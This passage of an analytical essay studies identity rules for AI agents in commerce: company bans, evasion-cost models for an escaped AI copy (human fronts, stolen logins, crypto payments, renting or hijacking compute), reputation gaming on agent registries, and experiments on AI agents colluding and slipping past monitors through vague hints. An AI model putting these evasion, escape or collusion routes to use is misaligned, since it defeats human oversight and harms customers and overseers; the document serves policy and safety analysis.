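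Several large companies began to refuse AI agents. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts about a month before United Airlines announced its own ban, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents moved money by using shared logins and reading the bank's web pages, methods he called "not secure", according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

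On 11 November, United (2026) announced that it would restrict "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants" on its own platforms and through travel agencies. It cited similar action by leaders in banking and retail, and encouraged others to consider such measures. This is close to how Brin would want refusal to spread, with each company that refuses making it easier for the next to do so.

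But United refuses agents that it hasn't authorised, whether or not it can identify them. A customer's permission isn't enough, and Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, reported that no authorisation agreements were in place. United would therefore have barred an agent with perfect credentials from booking, just as it would an anonymous one, and the credentials would have made the agent easier to recognise. Agents may still browse United's fares and present options to the customer, according to Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*.

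United's stated reasons for refusing AI agents concern ordinary mistakes and misuse. An agent with a customer's login might expose the customer's data, buy something by accident or spend frequent-flyer miles. Check-in also requires a human to confirm that the bags contain no explosives or other banned items. Better identification would help with some of these problems, but it wouldn't affect United's commercial reasons. O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent* quotes the chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying, "I don't want to create another middleman". In CBS News's *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline analyst Henry Harteveldt says United also wanted to avoid paying for a surge of flight searches by bots.

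Other companies made different choices. Southwest lets ChatGPT users see its flights, and Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible, according to Biometric Update. Channel NewsAsia's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reported that Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI and that Walmart has partnered with Meta's Muse. Walmart's security checks have still sometimes stopped Muse, which Walmart says was unintentional. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers such as Amazon to resist agents because they want to keep the human attention they can sell to advertisers. So far, whether a company refuses an agent seems to depend more on the company's business model than on the agent's credentials.

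Refusal can also spread through default settings. Engadget reported that since 15 September, new websites using Cloudflare have blocked agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the setting. Many owners probably never will, so a few infrastructure companies could spread a policy much faster than shops would by copying one another. But this default applies to pages with advertisements, so it would do little to keep agents off a checkout page that has none.

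Refusing agents doesn't cost most companies much yet. AI agents placed only 500 food orders and four ride requests among the 320 million trips and deliveries that Uber completed in Halloween week, according to UA.News' *United Airlines to restrict flight bookings via AI agents*, though Uber could presumably count only the agents it recognised. At Booking Holdings, traffic from language models accounted for less than 1 percent of room nights. Such low volumes make early refusal easier, but they also mean that the bans of 2026 are weak evidence of what companies will do if agents bring them a tenth of their sales. Michael Zureik, who advises Indicio, a credential company that sells an alternative to the bans, predicts that they will be short-lived because they turn away loyal customers.

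An AI seller can lose sales by disclosing that it is an AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers, but disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80 percent. These customers turned away an AI that had identified itself, which gives operators a strong reason to hide theirs. The effect may be smaller today because people have had years to get used to AI.

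### What the rule costs a system that can evade it

A hidden system may be able to evade the rule, however many businesses refuse to deal with it. A simple hypothetical model shows how evasion can limit the system's losses. Suppose the system wants trade worth V, and businesses that refuse unidentified systems control a share s of it. If the system stays unidentified, it loses sV. If it evades the rule, for example by paying a person to pose as the customer, it uses up resources worth e and faces an expected penalty f, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what it would then lose. The system picks the option that loses less, so its loss from the rule is the smaller of sV and e + f.

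If V is 100, s is 0.6, e is 5 and f is 10, the system would lose 60 without evasion but only 15 with it, so its loss from the rule is 15.

| Share of trade closed to unidentified systems | Cost of evasion, including the expected penalty | What the rule costs the system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15 | 10 |
| 60 percent | 15 | 15 |
| 95 percent | 15 | 15 |
| 60 percent | 40 | 40 |
| 60 percent | 80 | 60 |

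Once businesses with 15 percent of the trade refuse, further refusals may burden honest agents but cost this system nothing extra, because it can evade the rule cheaply. Hurting the system more requires making evasion more expensive, such as by checking who is behind an account or by catching more of the people who lend their accounts.

The cap is higher if evasion restores only part of the trade that refusal closes off. Suppose a human front could recover half of the 60 the system would otherwise lose. The system would pay 15 for the front and still lose 30, for a total of 45. If refusal spread to 95 percent of the trade, the total would rise to 62.5. Broad refusal therefore matters most for purchases that a front or a borrowed account can't easily make.

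As more businesses refuse unidentified agents, more hidden systems would look for fronts. That demand might raise the price of fronts, but it might also attract organised suppliers who make them cheaper and more reliable.

### Fronts, borrowed accounts and markets without names

A human front opens an account in his own name and buys what the system asks for. If an escaped copy wanted to spend $2,000 a month and the front took a tenth, the fee would be $200. The copy's dependence on the front may be a bigger problem than the fee. He legally controls the account, so he could keep the money, and the copy couldn't take him to court. He could also report the copy, although he might not know what he was working for. Someone who believes a foreign company has hired him to manage its accounts might ask few questions until a bank or the police contacted him.

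A hidden system can avoid opening a new account by using an existing customer's. Boris Kreiman, whose company builds AI agents, argued in O'Connell's article that bans push people towards giving their passwords to untrustworthy services. He has a commercial interest in opposing bans, but he may be right. A customer whose assistant has no way to identify itself and get service may let it log in as her. If many customers do this, undeclared software becomes normal in their accounts, so refusal could make a hidden system that has stolen a login harder to notice.

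Kreiman would prefer that companies give outside software limited access, as banks did with budgeting apps, and use safeguards much like those Loosemore recommends. These safeguards would also reduce what a hidden system could gain from a borrowed account.

Some markets don't require participants to identify themselves. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies x402, a system that lets software pay for online services with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value. When a program requests a service, the seller's server replies with a price. The program then resends the request with a signed payment authorisation, and an intermediary records the payment on a blockchain. No human has to approve the purchase, and anybody can create new buyer or seller identities.

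Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, buyers made 66.1 million such payments, with a median of one cent. The payments totaled $6.1 million, or about $39,000 a day. Roughly 50,000 sellers received an average of $121 each over the whole period. Some of the trade may not be real, because a seller can pay itself from a second account to look popular. The next-largest system for payments between machines handled only about $270,000.

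An escaped copy could buy small services in this market, but the market is tiny as a source of income. The figures measure how much software already spends on services from sellers that don't require identification. They don't cover the rest of the cryptocurrency economy, where a copy could also trade tokens or receive stolen money.

Buyers can be wary of new sellers even in a market where no one has to identify themselves. Ramji and colleagues, most of whom work at the research arm of Circle, a stablecoin company, propose ranking a seller by following payments outward from sellers that the buyer already uses. If other customers of those sellers also pay a new seller, its rating goes up. The new seller could fake such customers, but the fakes would have to spend real money at businesses it doesn't control. In simulations with 813 buyers, faking a high rating cost an attacker about 20 percent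 of what those buyers spent in total, compared with 0.9 percent under a common ranking method. An escaped copy selling services would face this cost if it faked a high rating, even if no one checked its identity. It could also earn the rating honestly, by doing good work until real customers came.

### Would an escaped copy be unable to buy computing power?

In the most hopeful version of the proposal, an escaped copy would be "unbanked". It couldn't lawfully open a bank account in its own name, so it would have no card and couldn't rent a computer. Arbel and colleagues single out computing power as the resource that an AI cannot run without, so the copy would stop running when its current computer shut down.

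The first step is sound, but the copy might still be able to rent a computer. Cloud companies commonly ask new customers for a payment card, so they rely partly on the issuing bank's identity check. The copy could use a stolen card or one belonging to a front. It could also look for a provider that accepts cryptocurrency, as some smaller ones do.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Without such a rule, each provider decides how much to check. Even a strict check would establish only who opened the account. Someone with a real passport acting as a front for the copy would pass, and so would an honest company whose account the copy had broken into.

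Money would limit the copy more than the lack of a bank account would. Suppose it needs eight advanced chips that rent for $3 an hour each, or about $17,500 a month in total. To earn this on x402, the copy would need about 1.5 percent of all the money buyers spent there, or roughly 750 times what the average seller took in. It would more likely work as a freelancer through a human front, or steal. A smaller model would need less, and one that ran only a few hours a day could survive on much less still.

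A copy might also avoid renting computing power. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres, citing a post by the AI company Anthropic. They propose registering AI agents and argue that organisations should admit only registered ones. But a copy running on hijacked home or office computers wouldn't need a cloud company to admit it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system capable of such attacks would have another way to get computing power, though the allegations don't show that an AI has kept itself running on hijacked computers.

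Refusal would probably be most effective against a copy that tried to grow. Renting eight chips may take only a card and an online form, but renting ten thousand usually means negotiating a contract with one of a few suppliers, which will want to know whether the customer can pay. A front would have to explain where millions of dollars came from. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts that markets with AI agents will adopt verification first in frequent, high-value relationships, and large computing contracts fit that description. A check on these contracts would also burden honest customers less, since they already sign in a company's name.

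A copy could try to stay below this threshold by renting a few chips from each of a thousand providers. It would then need many accounts, and the slow links between distant machines would hinder work that requires the chips to exchange a lot of data, such as training a large model. They would be much less of a problem for running many separate copies of itself, because each copy could work on its own.

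## Losing an identity and starting again under a new one

A copy that rents its chips through a thousand accounts loses very little when a provider catches it and closes one. Similarly, revoking an agent's identity deters it from cheating only if a new identity is worth less to it than the old one.

### Why newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* for internet users, who could drop one name and take another for free. Suppose a shop gives every new agent the same terms as an agent with four hundred good purchases. An agent that cheats the shop can register under a new name and get those terms back the same day, so its bad record doesn't affect how the shop treats it. The shop can prevent this only by giving newcomers worse terms, for example by limiting them to small orders paid in advance.

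Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players who already have good reputations. A cheat who changes names has to accept that treatment again, which is a reason not to cheat under the old name. But honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If 990 of a shop's 1,000 new agents are honest, the shop gives all of them worse terms to discourage the other ten.

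Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does, so a rule that spares honest newcomers can't do much better. Their proof covers a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. It doesn't directly cover two companies that trade every week, since either can punish the other by ending the relationship.

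*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides presenting a paper, lists two remedies: charging for identifiers and identifier commitments. If a cheat has to pay for each new name, a shop can trust newcomers sooner. But a fee high enough to deter a fraudster may also keep out a student with a home-made agent. A commitment gives each person one identifier that they can't replace. Personhood credentials limited to one per person could work like this. A shop that banned Dana Reyes's identifier would then ban her for good without learning her name. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, proposes something similar for online discussion, with non-transferable credentials that carry a person's standing without publicly revealing who they are.

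For AI agents, the limit on identities has to apply to the principal, because a rule of one identity per agent achieves little when starting another agent takes seconds.

### When cheating pays

An agent profits from cheating if the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of restarting. That cost is the re-entry fee plus the income the agent loses until others trust it again.

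To illustrate the condition with made-up numbers, suppose an agent loses 1 by re-entering under a new identity and 2 in each period that it is distrusted. If trust takes ten periods to return, the agent loses 21 by restarting. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, its expected loss is 10.5, so cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than that. If trust returns after one period, the threshold falls to 1.5.

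| Re-entry fee | Periods until trust returns | Chance of getting caught | Cheating pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 percent | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 percent | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 percent | 2.1 |

A high fee can deter cheating as well as a long period of distrust can, but neither deters much if cheats rarely get caught. Deterrence also depends on how likely other businesses are to hear about the cheating, because an agent that loses its credential at one shop and keeps its income everywhere else has hardly been punished.

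An operator can avoid most of the loss by preparing spare identities. If it runs ten agents that behave well for a year, it can cheat with one and move its business to the remaining nine, which others already trust. The spares may also have earned money during that year. To keep the threshold at 10.5, the issuer would have to know that all ten belong to the same operator and cancel them together.

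Increasing what an agent loses by restarting also hurts honest agents whose credentials are revoked by mistake. In the first row of the table, such an agent loses 21 without having gained anything. A revocation system harsh enough to deter cheats therefore needs a reliable appeals process.

### A better reputation can make cheating more tempting

The table treats the gain from cheating as fixed, but customers give larger orders to agents they trust, so an agent with a good reputation can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. An agent's reputation consists of a score and the length of the record supporting it, which together determine how much business the agent handles. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put into quality, or takes part of the money customers have entrusted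 to it and restarts with a worse reputation.

Suppose an agent handles $100 of orders per period, earns 6 percent of that in fees and could steal 70 percent of it, the shares used in the paper's simulations. If a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents to the agent today, all its present and future fees are worth $60. Stealing brings in $70, which is $10 more, ignoring the restart fee, the cost of good service and whatever the new identity earns. If a better reputation doubles the agent's orders, the advantage of stealing doubles to $20.

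The result reverses if the agent is more patient. When a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents today, the fees are worth $120, and honesty is worth $50 more to the agent than cheating. Doubling the orders raises that difference to $100. In general, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when θ is greater than f/(1−β), where θ is the share the agent can steal, f is the fee and β is the present value of a dollar in the next period. Gatta and colleagues derive this condition for agents that post no deposit and whose reputations change very slowly. In their simulations, the pattern begins to fail when reputations change faster.

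They also compared two outcomes for a cheat, keeping its name with a lower score or starting again under a new one. Forcing a restart generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was the agent's best choice, because a cheat that keeps its name also keeps its long record. This supports revoking credentials instead of relying on bad reviews. But new identities in these simulations started with a reputation of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a market that trusted newcomers more would lose much of the benefit.

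Another option is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example with the impatient agent, a deposit of 20 percent of its orders would cut the gain from stealing from $70 to $50. If tying up the $20 costs 3 percent per period, the value of an honest agent's fees would also fall, from $60 to $54, but honesty would still be worth $4 more than stealing. A deposit works even if a new name is free, since the agent has already handed over the money. But Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits never lead honest agents to put more effort into quality and can lead them to put in less, because the extra business becomes less profitable.

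All of this is theory and simulation, with no data from real markets. The model assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation and that the agent wants only money. A scheming system might want something else, such as access to a particular company's computers, and give up a valuable reputation to get it.

### Fake reputations on an open registry

Real data comes from ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three chains from the system's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

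One study counted 173,473 registered agents, but most seemed to be placeholders. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. The registry has kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of AI agent identities on blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October.

ERC-8004's software stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. They then removed every rating from these groups:

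| Chain | Reviewers flagged as suspect | Rated agents | Agents that keep any rating | Median cost of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5 percent | 1,559 | 1,312 (84 percent) | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2 percent | 4,310 | 954 (22 percent) | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6 percent | 28,592 | 3,770 (13 percent) | $0.0027 |

Across the three chains, fewer than one in five rated agents would keep any rating. The share is much higher on Ethereum than on the other two, perhaps partly because posting a rating costs more there, though still less than six cents.

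A shared source of money doesn't prove that reviewers are working together. Strangers might look connected if they withdrew their first coins from the same exchange, so the flagged shares could be too high. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score of 100. Seventy-nine of the wallets never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there.

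Some of the suspect ratings were unfavorable. Among Ethereum agents that had both suspect and other ratings, removing the suspect ones lowered the median score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the median by about 9 points.

On all three chains, one extra rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90. The registry also accepts numbers far outside the usual scale. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would have brought its average to zero. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against using unfiltered averages and expect other services to screen reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues say these services don't exist yet.

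If buyers relied on the raw scores, losing an identity here would cost an agent almost nothing. An agent with a bad reputation could register again and use a second wallet to give itself a perfect score for a few cents, plus the cost of registering. Under the earlier condition, the re-entry fee would be tiny and buyers would trust the agent again at once.

The study doesn't show that anyone lost money this way. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received just 70 cents, so little money was at stake. A registry full of placeholders may also attract more fake or careless reviews than a market where people buy things they need. Still, 70 cents is 259 times what a rating cost there, so faking one could already be worthwhile.

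Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent they are rating, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6 percent of the ratings that claimed such proof came from suspect reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking these proofs and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. Limiting influence by principal requires some way to tell which wallets have the same principal, and shared funding is an imperfect indicator.

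### Ratings based on payments

The payment-based ratings of Ramji and colleagues are expensive to fake. Suppose Reyes's agent has paid $10 to a translation service, and another customer has paid $4 to the same service and $6 to a new seller. These payments form a chain from Reyes's agent through the translation service and the other customer to the new seller. The rating counts the smallest payment in the chain, which is $4, so this customer adds 4 to the seller's rating.

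A dishonest seller can invent a customer and have it pay him $1,000. He keeps the money, so this costs him only transaction fees. But if the invented customer pays the translation service only one cent, the smallest payment in the chain is one cent, and he gains almost nothing. To match the honest seller's $4, he has to spend $4 at a business he doesn't own. If the ranking counted customers instead, he could invent hundreds of them and pay only the fees.

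Ratings of this kind can also be useful to buyers. For 23.6 percent of buyers, the best version's top-ranked seller was the new seller they chose next, compared with 3.7 percent for a ranking by number of customers. This measures popularity more than quality, though, because a buyer may choose a bad seller.

The protection depends on whether the sellers a buyer already uses are honest. An attacker could run a cheap, genuine service for a few months and then use its customers to promote a dishonest one. If an escaped copy needs translations or data anyway, it can buy them from the businesses that will raise its rating, so that money isn't wasted.

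This system still puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. However good its work is, a new seller gets no rating until it wins a customer who has also used one of the buyer's existing sellers.

AgentValve instead limits how much honest agents can lose. Each agent sets a maximum amount of trust in each agent it knows, and a payment can go through only along a chain of these trust links with enough trust left. Bad feedback uses up the trust permanently, while good feedback makes it available again. If honest agents have two links to a group of cheats, each worth $10, the cheats can put at most $20 at risk, no matter how many new identities they create. The limit held when Zhang and colleagues tested it with up to 10,000 false identities.

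Under AgentValve's limit, a cheating agent's new identity is worth little at first because it has to win new trust from honest agents. New sellers pay a fee for their first link, which comes from an agent in a set that someone has to choose and everyone assumes to be honest. The system also costs about $0.04 to $0.21 per ordinary payment on Ethereum, which is too much for a market where the median payment is one cent.

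### Copies, and systems that expect replacement

These calculations assume that whoever gains from cheating also bears the loss. That may not be true when many copies of one model are running. Suppose one of the home assistant's eighteen copies cheats and loses its credential. If the copies share the same aims, the other seventeen can take over its work and may lose very little. The copy that cheated might have shut down within minutes anyway.

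An issuer could cancel all eighteen credentials together. With the numbers in the first row of the table, the expected loss would rise from 10.5 to 189. This would strongly deter a group with common aims, but it would be unfair to copies uninvolved in the misconduct. The issuer would also need to know which copies belong together, which is the problem that thick identity is supposed to solve.

An issuer could go further and cancel every credential for that version of the model, but this would stop the agents of perhaps a million other customers. It might do so if the version had a dangerous fault, much as a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes. Few issuers would do it just because one agent stole a laptop, so the threat wouldn't be believable for ordinary cheating. Even a believable threat might not deter the model, because a copy has no reason to fear the wider cancellation unless it cares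 what happens to the other copies.

A system that expects its developer to replace it soon may not care about its reputation. In the earlier example, the more patient agent's fees were worth $120 to it, and it could steal $70. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in each period that its developer will replace it, and it doesn't care what happens afterwards. Its fees are then worth only about $62, so stealing becomes the better choice. A deposit may still deter it, but only if it would lose the money before it was replaced.

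An account can keep its reputation when a newer model takes over, so a system that shared its successor's aims would have a reason to protect the account. Palisade's shutdown tests don't show whether a model would give up a gain today to preserve a reputation for its successor.

The principal will usually outlast the model. If Reyes would lose her own access to shops when her agent cheats, she has a reason to choose a careful agent and limit what it can spend, even if that penalty doesn't deter the agent. This works only if she can tell a careful agent from a careless one. An escaped copy has no principal who would lose access, and a human front who expects to lose the account may charge more for the next one.

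## Whether visible identities hinder or help collusion between AI systems

Parties collude when they are supposed to act independently but coordinate at someone else's expense, as when rival sellers agree to keep prices high. Copies of one home assistant may share the same aims and need no agreement, but agents that belong to strangers have to find each other first. A rule that makes every agent show its identity can expose the copies as a single party, but it may also help the strangers' agents choose partners to collude with.

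### One owner behind twenty bidders

Suppose a city asks for bids to clean its offices, and twenty AI agents offer prices between $95,000 and $120,000. The city takes the lowest and thinks it got a competitive price. If one company owns all twenty agents, nobody competed, and a real rival might have asked for $80,000. Thin identity would reveal this, because every agent would trace back to the same principal and the city would count one bidder. Likewise, the operator on Base who funded 80 wallets to give perfect scores would have counted as one reviewer.

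A registry could give each principal a single pseudonym for the auction, and the city could reject any second bid under that pseudonym without knowing the principal's name. To appear as twenty bidders, the company would then need nineteen other people or companies to register agents for it. Recruiting them would cost money, and each of them could later testify against the company.

Identities also help investigators link records from different services. Suppose two suppliers raise the price of printer paper on the same five Mondays. A marketplace records the prices, and a messaging service records the messages. If agents used the same identifier on both, an investigator could tell whether the agent that sent a message on Sunday night also changed a price on Monday morning. Provenance might also show that both suppliers rent the same pricing software, which could explain the matching prices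 even if their agents never communicated.

But if twenty separate companies own the twenty bidding agents, and the agents secretly agree on a price, every credential is still genuine. The city would see twenty principals and be more confident than before that the auction was competitive.

### When it pays to approach a stranger

An agent that wants to fix prices risks being reported when it approaches a peer. Let q be the chance that the peer is willing, G the agent's gain from finding a partner, and L its loss if the peer reports it. The agent can expect to gain from approaching the peer if qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(G + L).

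With G = 10 and L = 40, approaching a peer is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.8. If half of all peers are willing, an approach has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 20, so the agent is better off keeping quiet. If peers with a certain visible label are willing 90 percent of the time, approaching one of them has an expected gain of 9 and an expected loss of 4, so the label changes the agent's decision.

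It wouldn't do so at every level of risk. The table keeps G at 10 and varies the loss:

| Loss if the peer reports | q must exceed | Peer without a label (q = 0.5) | Peer with the label (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | Approach | Approach |
| 40 | 0.80 | Keep quiet | Approach |
| 200 | 0.95 | Keep quiet | Keep quiet |

Hiding the labels achieves nothing if colluders have so little to lose that they will approach anyone, or so much to lose that even a good label wouldn't persuade them to approach a peer. The condition also assumes that every unwilling peer reports the approach. If only one in four did, the expected loss from approaching an unwilling peer would fall from 40 to 10, and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

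Several kinds of identity could raise q. One is an identity that shows a peer runs on the same model, since that peer may reason the same way. Another is a lasting record, which might show that a seller has always followed its rivals' price increases and never undercut them. AI disclosure would raise q much less, since it only separates agents from humans.

A label can also lower q. If one model had a reputation for reporting, colluders would avoid agents running on it and concentrate on the rest. Investigators could run decoy agents with the label that colluders look for, which would make every agent with that label a riskier partner.

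Once colluders have found each other, they have to stop each other from cheating. A seller that secretly undercuts its partners wins extra customers, and the partners can punish it only if they know who did it. A lasting identity makes punishment easier. If the identity is hard to replace, it also discourages a member from cheating the cartel, just as it discourages an agent from cheating its customers.

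### Whether agents cooperate more with their own kind

Two sellers who could fix prices face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If they cooperate, their customers pay more. Experiments on whether AI models cooperate more with similar models are therefore relevant to collusion, even when the game has no customers.

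*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the score was 80 percent, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

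A simple calculation can explain the switch. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Both players are defecting, and one considers cooperating instead. If the other player would make the same change with probability b, the expected payoff from cooperating is 2b, compared with 1 from continuing to defect. Cooperating is better when b is above one half, the same threshold Kundu and colleagues derive for their game.

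Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the other agent to do anything. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker, so it defected even at 100 percent.

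The similarity score could influence models even when it was meaningless, which is worrying for anyone designing identity labels. In a later test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. However, cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players, so a similarity label may help a cartel of ten sellers less than it helps a pair.

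A model's name has less predictable effects than a similarity score. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a game of twenty rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Two players who gave everything would each end the round with 16 points, but either could do better by giving nothing while the other still gave everything. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

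The effect of telling a model it was playing itself depended on the prompt's other instructions. When instructed to favour the common good, GPT-4o gave about 2 points less per round on average if told it was playing itself. When instructed to favour its own payoff, it gave between 1 and 3 points more. The largest average change for any model was about 4 points. But when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and no longer reminded the models each round whom they were playing, no average change exceeded 1.3 points. GPT-4o instructed to favour its own payoff then usually gave slightly less when told it was playing itself.

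In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when it knew the other players were copies of itself, the opposite of what it did in the two-player games.

Labels harmed cooperation most in larger groups. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models into games where the whole group won or lost together. In one game, at least three-quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. Each agent voted and messaged two others in every round, and the researchers ran each set-up 50 times.

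When agents could see each other's family, they split into factions by family, although nothing in the game rewarded it. This happened in all 24 set-ups with family labels and in none of the 12 without. Groups with labels needed about 30 percent more rounds to decide, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. Agents still split by label when the researchers shuffled the labels so that every one was false, and they also formed factions around meaningless colours such as teal and coral.

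### Why the results differ, and what the games leave out

The experiments measured cooperation with different partners. Kundu and colleagues measured how a model treated one similar partner, whereas Del Giudice and colleagues measured whether a mixed group could agree, which is harder when agents favour their own kind. Both results are consistent with labels strengthening cooperation within groups and weakening it between them. If a buyer faces ten sellers and four run on the same model, that could mean a tight cartel among those four and tougher competition from the other six.

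The information also differed. A similarity score of 90 percent suggests that the other player will choose as the model does, whereas a model given only a name has to infer how the other player will choose. A model that expects its twin to be selfish has a reason to give less. Kundu and colleagues cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike, not on whether they ran on the same model. If that holds more widely, provenance would help colluders only when they knew how a particular model tends to reason.

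None of these games had a victim, a regulator or any money at stake. The agents had no principals with competing interests. Labels are valuable because approaching the wrong peer is risky, but in these games nobody could lose anything by doing so. Long and Teplica call theirs a "small toy setting" and warn against generalising from it to real risks. Agents have coordinated outside such games, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but that incident doesn't show what difference labels make. The experiments do show that many models respond to identity labels without being told to, and that nobody can yet predict in which direction a new model will respond.

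### Finding a partner in public

One study, *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), tested the search for a partner, though without identity labels. The researchers placed three, five or seven agents in a simulated workplace chat about a software project. Two of the agents had a secret second task, which was to work out which other agent shared it and name that agent privately. They had up to fifteen rounds, and their colleagues and an AI monitor could see everything they wrote in the chat. The researchers ran 30 trials for each model and group size.

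With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two agents found each other without any advice on how to do it in 70 percent of trials with three agents, 43 percent with five and 37 percent with seven. Random guessing would have worked in 25, 6 and 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without advice. With advice, Claude's success rate rose to between 60 and 90 percent, so it had the ability but didn't use it unprompted. GPT-5.1 improved less and rarely succeeded in the largest group.

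Success became rarer as the group grew, which suggests that a label could help colluders by narrowing their search. A model name would not have narrowed it, because all the agents in a trial, including the honest ones, ran on the same model. A record of each agent's past actions, or of whom it worked for, might have been more useful.

The monitors did poorly. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest agents, they caught 17 to 45 percent of Gemini's unaided successes. Describing the agents' usual strategies to the monitors beforehand raised this to only 27 to 54 percent.

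In a simpler game with a known accomplice, Kaushik and colleagues also found that a monitor may recognize a veiled proposal and still punish it lightly. In 81 to 99 percent of the cases they examined, the monitor's reasoning identified the vague message as an attempt to collude. When the monitor held back, its reasoning cited the sender's ability to plausibly deny this. Vagueness therefore lowers L in the earlier condition. If it cut the loss from 40 to 8, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.44. An agent could then profitably approach an unlabeled stranger, so hiding identities would do little to stop agents that are good at hinting.

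### Bidders who knew their rivals

The best evidence on how visible identities affect collusion comes from companies. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies in particular areas. In its 1990s auctions, bidding on all the licences stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid, and every bidder could see who had bid what.

This let bidders threaten each other. Suppose company A wanted the licence for market 11, and company B kept outbidding it. A could look up a market where B was winning and place a bid there ending in 011. B would understand that A would keep raising B's costs there until B left market 11 alone. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, by Cramton and Schwartz, calls this "code bidding". A bidder could also retaliate without a code if the meaning was clear anyway. Both methods depended on visible identities, because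 A had to know where B was winning.

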